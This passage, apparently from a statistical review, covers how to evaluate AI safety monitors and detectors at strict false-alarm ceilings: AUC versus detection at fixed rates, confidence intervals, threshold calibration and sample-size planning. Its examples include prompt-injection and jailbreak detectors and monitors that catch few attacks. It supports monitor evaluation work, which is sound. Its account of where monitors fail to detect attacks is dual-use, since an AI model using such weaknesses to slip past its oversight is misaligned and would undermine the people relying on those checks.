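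The area is informative only if the test set has the same mixture as the deployment, which is rare. Carlini and colleagues chose detection and false-alarm rates over precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) adds that finding the precision at a fixed detection rate is usually infeasible. An operator can instead calculate precision for several estimates of the base rate.

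The area under the precision-recall curve still averages over thresholds. That average includes high detection rates that the operator may be unable to reach without exceeding the false-alarm ceiling.

### Hand's objection and Flach's reply

In 2009, the statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection to the AUC, that it measures different detectors by different standards. He assumed that an operator always uses the best threshold for the costs of false alarms and misses. Every point on a concave ROC curve is the best one for some ratio of those costs, so averaging over the curve means averaging over cost ratios. But the weight given to each ratio depends on the detector's own scores.

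The operating points where the curve's slope is between 1 and 10 are the best ones for a certain range of views on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. Under the equal-spread model, these points cover about 17% of the horizontal axis for a detector with an AUC of 0.90 and about 4% for one with an AUC of 0.99. The same range therefore counts about four times as much in the first detector's average as in the second's, although the relative harm of the two errors depends on the operator's situation and not on the detector.

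Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which fixes the weights in advance for all detectors. Let c be the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. His default weight is 6c(1 − c), which is greatest when the two errors are equally bad. That default suits few safety monitors, because it gives only 0.03% of the total weight to cases in which a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator using the measure should replace the default with weights that reflect the actual losses. Someone who knows those losses well can instead choose the threshold that minimizes the expected loss.

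Peter Flach and colleagues replied in 2011 that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that operators always use the best threshold. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of an item drawn at random, and that all values of c are equally likely. With a suitable scale for the costs, the expected loss is then

½ + π(1 − π)(1 − 2A),

where π is the base rate and A the AUC. Every detector faces the same weights, and a higher AUC always means a lower loss. For those who do want to consider only the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommended the area under a curve of costs as a simpler alternative to Hand's measure.

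The reply shows that the AUC can be a consistent average, but no operator with a false-alarm ceiling would set the threshold at the score of a random item. If one item in 1,000 is bad, the random item is nearly always good, and a threshold at its score flags half of all good items on average. The expected loss is 0.4992 for an AUC of 0.90 and 0.5000 for random scores. Hand's objection is now somewhat weaker as a point of logic, but operators still have reason to want a number that reflects how they will set the threshold.

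### Partial area

Partial area is a compromise between the full AUC and a single point. It is the area under the detection curve between two chosen false-alarm rates, usually zero and a ceiling α. Dividing by α turns it into an average detection rate:

(1/α) × ∫ D(f) df, from f = 0 to f = α,

where D(f) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate f. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it for membership inference alongside detection at low fixed rates, arguing that an average over the low range is more stable than a single point, and treats the full AUC as supplementary.

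Partial area still includes thresholds that an operator would not use. With α = 10%, one detector might catch 40% of bad items at every false-alarm rate up to 10%, while another climbs steadily from zero to 80%. Both average 40%, but the second catches twice as many bad items as the first at a 10% false-alarm rate and only 8% at a 1% rate. When two curves cross, the choice of range can also decide which detector has the larger partial area.

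*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) benchmarks detectors of AI-written text with a weighted AUC instead of a sharp cut-off. The weight halves with each five-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate, so half of the total weight lies below 5%, but only 13% lies below 1%. Most of the weight therefore still falls on thresholds that are too lenient for a teacher who must almost never accuse an honest student.

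They multiply the result by a stability score, because a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all kinds of text. The score is based on how much the false-alarm rate varies between settings when each setting uses the threshold that maximises its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. But because the threshold can change with the setting, the score misses much of the problem. If all the detector's scores rise by the same amount from news articles to product reviews, the best threshold rises with them and the stability score stays perfect, while a fixed threshold would produce many more false alarms on the reviews.

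### AI-text detectors that change places

*DWT-Fusion* (Özdaş and Osmanoğlu, 2026) reports enough results to show whether the choice of measure changes which detector does best. It tests twelve detectors of AI-written text on three collections. The detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is. Some average this over the text, others measure how much it fluctuates, and four combine several versions of the fluctuation measures by voting. In a hard vote, each version votes yes or no, and in a soft vote, their scores are averaged. Weighted votes count some versions more than others.

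The table shows six of the detectors on M4, a collection of about 163,000 texts from several domains and languages.

| Detector | AUC | Precision-recall area | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted hard vote | 0.848 | 0.860 | 26.2% | 12.4% |
| Equal hard vote | 0.846 | 0.848 | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| Weighted soft vote | 0.842 | 0.863 | 32.5% | 12.8% |
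| Equal soft vote | 0.819 | 0.851 | 31.7% | 6.4% |
| Average log rank | 0.775 | 0.736 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood-rank ratio | 0.774 | 0.821 | 31.9% | 11.5% |

The last two detectors have nearly the same AUC, but one catches seven times as many generated texts as the other at a 1% false-alarm rate. The likelihood-rank ratio also catches twice as many as the equal hard vote, whose AUC is 0.07 higher. The order changes again at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, where the equal soft vote falls well behind the likelihood-rank ratio. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the M4 test set has more than 57,000 human texts.

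On HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, a detector based on average entropy (the language model's uncertainty about the next word) has an AUC of 0.956. It catches 85% of generated texts at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 1.7% at 1%. A detector based on average rank has a lower AUC of 0.927 but catches 58% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

MAGE, the hardest collection, has the most complete reversal between AUC and detection rate. Average entropy has the lowest AUC of the twelve detectors (0.601) but the highest detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Those detection rates are only 2.3% and 0.5%, so nobody should use it at such strict limits. The weighted hard vote has the highest AUC (0.747) but catches only 1.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it has the highest detection rate, 17.8%.

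Picking the detector with the highest AUC gives the best detection at a 1% false-alarm rate only on HC3. Picking by precision-recall area does so on HC3 and M4, but not on MAGE. At 0.1%, picking by AUC never gives the best detector, and picking by precision-recall area does so only on M4. These results may exaggerate the disagreement, because Özdaş and Osmanoğlu chose the language model behind each single-score detector by its AUC on the test data. A different model might have caught more at 1%.

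### Training for partial area

Gao tested the effect of training a monitor for low false-alarm rates, not just reporting its performance at them. Gao retrained the activation monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, maximising partial area over false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%, and set a new certified threshold. The table compares the original and retrained monitors at the 10% setting.

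| Version | AUC | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Trained for partial area | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

Someone selecting by AUC would have rejected the second version, even though it catches more refusals with fewer false alarms and is therefore better at this setting however the two errors are weighted.

The same idea failed at the 5% setting, where a version aimed at that ceiling caught 57.4% of refusals, down from 71.9%. This is possibly because a narrower range leaves fewer high-scoring harmless examples to learn from, but Gao did not establish the cause. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, and presents the experiment as a counterexample to selecting by AUC, not as a recommended way to train monitors.

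## Sampling noise when detection rates are small

Several of the low detection rates above were measured on a few dozen bad items, and their thresholds depend on a handful of high-scoring good items. Another sample of the same size could have given quite different rates. This sampling error can be calculated, and for detection at a strict false-alarm ceiling it is often several times larger than people expect.

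### Is detection above the false-alarm rate?

A detector that flags bad items no more often than good ones is useless. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) tested language-model judges that compare an AI-written clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. The best of their eight basic designs flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact (73 of 879) and 6.5% of complete notes (22 of 336).

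If the judge were useless, both groups would have the same flag rate p, and the best estimate of it would be 95 of 1,215, or 7.8%. The standard error of the gap would then be

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)) = √(0.078 × 0.922 × (1/879 + 1/336)) = 1.72 percentage points,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good records. The measured gap is 1.76 points, or 1.02 standard errors. A useless judge would show a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The usual requirement is a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which a useless judge would exceed, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time.

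### Repeated runs and shared sources

Even 1.02 is too high, because the judge read the same 293 flawed notes and 112 complete ones three times. If it flags a note on the first run, it will probably flag that note again, so the second and third runs add little information. Across all eight designs, the judges repeated their verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey sampling for this loss of information. If each note has k verdicts with correlation ρ between them, the variance is larger than for independent verdicts by a factor of

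1 + ρ(k − 1).

With three runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2 and the gap shrinks to 0.72 standard errors. If the repeats were identical, the factor would be 3 and the gap would shrink to about 0.6, the same as for a single run over 293 and 112 notes at these rates.

Pooling repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. Two other designs, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete, flagged 40% to 42% of the flawed notes and 32% of the complete ones. When every verdict is counted separately, those gaps are 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. When Fox and colleagues counted each note once, using the majority of its three verdicts, the gaps fell to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors.

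Notes from the same consultation aren't independent either, because they share a transcript. A confusing transcript may lead the judge to flag several of them. Fox and colleagues therefore resampled whole consultations to calculate their intervals. To do this for the gap between detection and false alarms, one draws 112 consultations at random from the set of 112, allowing repeats, and keeps every note and every run from each. One then recalculates the gap, repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

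This procedure also keeps each complete note together with the flawed notes from the same consultation. If a transcript makes the judge more likely to flag both, some of the noise cancels in the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Resampling by source can therefore narrow an interval as well as widen it.

The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. Standard software can fail to detect the grouping. When *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated grouped test questions, its first version used a common statistical model that estimated the variation between groups as zero. Methods that adjust for groups also tend to understate the error when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups.

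With 293 and 112 independent notes, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +7 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 standard errors doesn't prove that the judge is useless. But a judge that caught a quarter of the omissions at this false-alarm rate would have a gap of 18 points, which would almost certainly have shown up in this test. An 80% chance of confirming a true gap of only 1.8 points would have required about 3,500 independent notes of each kind.

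### No detections and other small counts

In the activation-probe audit, one of Gao's monitors caught none of 38 attack cases. If its true detection rate is D, the probability of that result is (1 − D)³⁸. The probability falls to 5% when

D = 1 − 0.05^(1/38) = 7.6%.

If a monitor catches none of 38 attacks, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its detection rate is 7.6%. A monitor with a true detection rate of 5% would miss all 38 in about one test in seven.

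The usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives an interval of zero width. Resampling the 38 cases at a fixed threshold also gives zero width, because no resample contains a detection.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For an observed rate p among n items, and with z = 1.96, its ends are

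(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The table applies both methods to counts from the cases.

| Count | Observed rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack cases caught, 0 of 38 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9.2% |
| Attack cases caught, 2 of 38 | 5.3% | −1.8% to 12.4% | 1.5% to 17.3% |
| Runs with false claims caught, 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 6.3% to 31.5% | 9.5% to 34.2% |
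| Harmless cases flagged, 14 of 75 | 18.7% | 9.8% to 27.5% | 11.5% to 28.9% |

The upper limit for 0 of 38 is 9.2% here rather than 7.6% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The 14 false alarms among 75 harmless cases came from a threshold that Gao set to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%. The usual interval for that rate just includes 10%, but the Wilson interval doesn't. Gao used exact binomial intervals, which are generally a little wider than Wilson intervals. For 2 of 38, the exact interval runs from 0.6% to 17.8%.

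### The threshold is also an estimate

All of these intervals are calculated for a fixed threshold. But researchers who report detection at a 1% false-alarm rate usually estimate the threshold from a sample of good items, and another sample would have given a different threshold.

Let D be the true detection rate at the ceiling α. Even at exactly the right threshold, the share of n₁ bad items that score above it would vary by chance, with variance D(1 − D)/n₁.

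The good items add a second error. At the right threshold, the share of n₀ good items above it would be α + u, where u is a chance error with variance α(1 − α)/n₀. If u is positive, the sample contains too many high scorers, and the researcher raises the threshold until only a share α remains above it. The real false-alarm rate at that threshold is then about α − u. If the detection curve has slope r at this point, the detection rate changes by about −ru. The bad and good items are separate samples, so the two variances add up to

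D(1 − D)/n₁ + r²α(1 − α)/n₀.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, derive the same expression for randomized experiments, with treated people in place of the bad items and untreated people in place of the good ones. There it is an upper limit on the variance, because both groups come from one fixed population.

The slope matters because detection curves are steepest at low false-alarm rates. Take the equal-spread model with an AUC of 0.90, a 1% ceiling, 432 bad items and 585 good ones. The detection rate is 30.4% and the slope is 13.1, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate shifts detection by 1.3 points. The standard errors are

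- 2.2 points from the bad items, which would be the whole error if the threshold were known;
- 5.4 points from the threshold;
- 5.8 points from both together.

A 95% interval for the detection rate would therefore run from about 19% to 42%. Doubling the number of bad items would reduce the standard error from 5.8 to only 5.6 points, while doubling the number of good ones would reduce it to 4.4.

The AUC is much steadier. Hanley and McNeil's formula for its variance is

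(A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that two random bad items both outscore one good item, and Q₂ is the chance that one bad item outscores two good ones. Q₁ can be approximated as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A). For the same numbers of items, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.011, which gives an interval from 0.88 to 0.92.

### Two judges with similar rates and different intervals

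The counts of 432 and 585 come from Liu's AgentDojo test of prompt-injection detectors. At a 1% false-alarm rate in that test, the Qwen judge had a detection rate of 57.4%, with an interval from 52.5% to 62.7%. The Llama judge's rate was almost the same, at 55.3%, but its interval was much wider, from 26.6% to 75.2%.

If both thresholds were known, each interval would extend about 4.7 points on either side of the estimate. Qwen's is barely wider than that, so its detection curve must be almost flat near the 1% false-alarm rate. Llama's interval is five times as wide, which implies a slope of about 30. Liu attributes this to a few harmless outputs with high scores. If a resample leaves most of them out, the threshold drops sharply and detection rises sharply, but if it includes them more than once, the threshold rises and detection falls sharply.

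Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because Liu resampled outputs individually and the 585 good ones are 195 outputs counted three times. With 195 good items in the equal-spread example, the standard error would be 9.6 points instead of 5.8, even if all 432 injected outputs were independent.

In *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024) simulated how often two 95% intervals contain the true detection rate when the threshold is set from the data. The first, the Wilson interval, ignores noise in the threshold. The second comes from resampling good and bad items separately, then setting the threshold again and measuring detection there for each resample.

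| Items in each group | False-alarm rate | True detection | Average estimate | Wilson contains truth | Resampling contains truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 30% | 31% | 59% | 84% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 10% | 22% | 37% | 40% |
| 60 | 2.2% | 30% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| 60 | 6.7% | 50% | 52% | 72% | 96% |

Resampling does much better at a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, but neither method works at 0.3%. With 30 good items, the measured false-alarm rate changes in steps of 3.3 points, so both of the lower rates give the same threshold, the highest good score, and the same average estimate of 31%. Resampling can't correct this because it only reuses scores already in the sample.

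An operator with a threshold already in use needs to know detection at that threshold rather than at a fixed false-alarm rate. The software paper *pROC* gives a medical example in which the interval for detection is 26% to 54% at a fixed threshold and 33% to 69% at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. The operator can calculate one Wilson interval for detection and another for the false-alarm rate, each from new items. Uncertainty about the threshold then appears in the interval for the false-alarm rate, which an operator with a false-alarm ceiling can compare with that ceiling.

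### Certifying a ceiling

If exactly 1% of the calibration items exceed a threshold, the false-alarm rate on new items will be above 1% about half the time. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate will not exceed 1% must set a higher threshold.

The highest threshold that calibration data can provide is the highest score in the set. It is too low only if every calibration item scored below the level that a share α of all good items exceed. Each item does so with probability 1 − α, so for m independent items the probability is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this at or below a chance of error δ, the operator needs

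m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.05, this gives the 29 and 59 good items that Gao needed for ceilings of 10% and 5%. A 1% ceiling requires 299 good items, and a 0.1% ceiling requires 2,995. Gao credits Tong, Feng and Li with similar minimum-sample rules from 2018.

The calibration items must be independent and come from the same source as the traffic the detector will screen. Gao's AgentDojo test had 602 scored runs, but they came from only 82 cases, and repeated runs of one case don't count as separate items.

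Having just enough items to certify a threshold also lowers detection, as it did for Gao's high-stakes requests. With at least 473 items, one can score above a certified 1% threshold, and with at least 628, two can.

### Choosing on the test data

Noise does more damage when the same test is used both to choose the best prompt for a judge and to report that prompt's score. Suppose that ten prompts are equally good, that each really catches 30% of bad items, and that each measured rate has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to catch about 39% on average, which is 9 points too high. Testing all ten on the same items correlates their errors, and with a correlation of 0.5 the inflation falls to about 6 points. For the AUC, with a standard error of 0.011, the inflation is less than 0.02 in both cases.

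Choosing the threshold with the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate has a similar effect. If a judge gave random, finely graded scores to 293 flawed notes and 112 complete ones, its detection rate at that threshold would exceed its false-alarm rate by about 7 percentage points on average. The 1.8-point gap at the start of this section doesn't have this problem, because Fox and colleagues fixed the judge's threshold before the run. They also set aside 151 pairs of notes from 47 consultations before their later search for better prompts, and never used them in the search.

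Choosing the threshold that gives exactly 1% false alarms on the test set, as Liu did, is less harmful than choosing the one that gives the best result. It mainly hides how much the false-alarm rate would vary on new data.

Medical researchers often encounter unstable thresholds. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* describes 27 studies of one depression questionnaire that arrived at 17 different best thresholds, from 7 to 27. One of those studies had only six positive cases. A study of a blood marker for liver cancer, *PIVKA-II and hematological parameters in hepatocellular carcinoma and non-malignant chronic liver disease*, estimated that the marker's AUC of 0.754 was too high by less than 0.001. But the best threshold ranged from 59 to 716 units across resamples of the patients.

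Fitting the detector itself on the test data invalidates the intervals too. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that standard intervals for the AUC and for points on the curve apply to a scoring rule fixed in advance.

Running many comparisons has the same effect as trying many prompts. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges flag a note more often when a fact is completely missing than when traces of it remain. One of the 24 comparisons had a p-value of 0.022, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large 2.2% of the time. Adjusted for all 24 comparisons, the p-value was 0.54, so they treat the difference as only suggestive. *evalci* makes this adjustment over every comparison, including those a user might be tempted to leave out.

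### Fitting a curve to the tail

A researcher who has too few good items for a strict false-alarm ceiling can fit a smooth curve to all the scores and estimate the detection rate from it. This estimate has less chance error because the fit uses every item instead of the few near the threshold. The curve also provides an estimate at false-alarm rates for which the data contain no examples.

The detection rate implied by an AUC depends heavily on the assumed shape of the score distributions. Under the equal-spread normal model, an AUC of 0.90 gives 30% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate and 10% at 0.1%. If the scores instead follow exponential distributions, with high scores more common among bad items, the detection rate at false-alarm rate α is αᵏ for some constant k, and the AUC is 1/(1 + k). An AUC of 0.90 then gives 60% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate and 46% at 0.1%.

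More data of the same kind won't correct the bias from assuming the wrong shape for the score distribution. When Dowd and colleagues fitted normal distributions to exponentially distributed scores, the bias remained after they doubled the sample. A more flexible method, which fits the detection curve without assuming how the scores are distributed, had little bias. But their samples had at most 60 items per group, so these results are weak evidence about false-alarm rates below 1%.

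Li and Yu fit only the tail of the curve. They ordinarily estimate its slope by comparing detection slightly above and below the chosen false-alarm rate, over a distance of about 1/√n. With 1,017 items, that is about 3 percentage points, so at a 1% false-alarm rate the range would extend below zero. For the tail, they instead assume that detection is roughly proportional to a power of the false-alarm rate and estimate the slope from that. This method can handle sparse data, but it still requires the expected number of items above the threshold to grow with the sample in both groups.

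Gao mentions recent work that models the low end of monitors' detection curves, including a Redwood Research proposal that detection and false-alarm rates form a straight line when both are converted to log-odds. Gao's own audit uses only observed scores instead of extrapolating. This can be wiser, because a smooth curve fitted to the jailbreak detector MTK's results at higher false-alarm rates would have missed its sudden drop from 100% to 11% detection on one attack family.

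A fitted curve is useful for planning a study or for smoothing noise where there are some observations. It is a poor basis for promising that a detector will stay within a false-alarm ceiling, because that depends on a few good items, and the curve replaces those items with an assumption.

### A sample-size plan

Suppose a company wants to screen agent sessions for attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per session. A pilot suggests an AUC of about 0.90 and roughly normal scores, with equal spreads for attacks and benign sessions. The company wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the 1% limit, and an estimate of the detection rate that is accurate to within 5 percentage points.

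Calibrating the detector first requires good sessions. The next table shows the benefit of using larger sets of them. Its detection rates are the model's values at the average false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, detection would be 30%.

| Good sessions for calibration | Most that may exceed the threshold | Average real false-alarm rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 18% |
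| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.78% | 27% |
| 20,000 | 176 | 0.88% | 29% |

Going from 299 to 5,000 sessions raises detection by half without any change to the detector. Another 15,000 would add only two points, so 5,000 is a reasonable choice if good sessions are easy to collect.

The company then fixes the threshold and runs the detector on new attacks. For an expected detection rate of 27%, the number needed is

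n₁ = 0.27 × 0.73 × (1.96/0.05)² = 303.

The pilot's estimate of the detection rate may be wrong. Sampling error is largest when the true rate is 50%, which would require 385 attacks, so collecting 385 is enough whatever the true rate is.

These should be 385 separate attacks. If the company instead wrote 77 attacks and made five versions of each, and verdicts on versions of the same attack had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be three times as large. The company would then need 1,155 versions, from 231 attacks, for the same accuracy. Adding a new attack improves accuracy more than adding another version of an existing one. For the calibration set, the company should take only one session from each customer, or from each group of similar sessions if something other than the customer makes them alike.

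The company should also test the fixed threshold on 5,000 new good sessions from its current traffic. If the calibration set was representative, about 39 will trigger an alarm, and the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate will run from 0.57% to 1.06%. If the real rate has risen to 2%, about 100 will trigger an alarm, and the company will know it has to recalibrate.

A research group that only wants to report detection at a 1% false-alarm rate can set the threshold and measure detection on the same data set, but it must then account for both terms of the variance. For the same accuracy of 5 points either way, it needs about 7,500 good items if it has 500 bad ones, or about 3,900 good items if it has 1,000 bad ones.

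Comparing two detectors can take more bad items than measuring one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reproduces a calculation by Miller for two models that answer the same questions. If v is the variance of the difference between them on one question and d is the true average difference, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires

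n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d².

With v = 1/9 and d = 0.03, that is about 969 questions. For two detectors with fixed thresholds, a variance of 1/9 means that they disagree on about one attack in nine. The company would therefore need about 969 attacks to have a good chance of confirming a three-percentage-point difference between them.

A team that can collect only 100 independent good sessions can't certify that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. It could certify a 5% limit and send alarms to a second check instead of stopping the agent.
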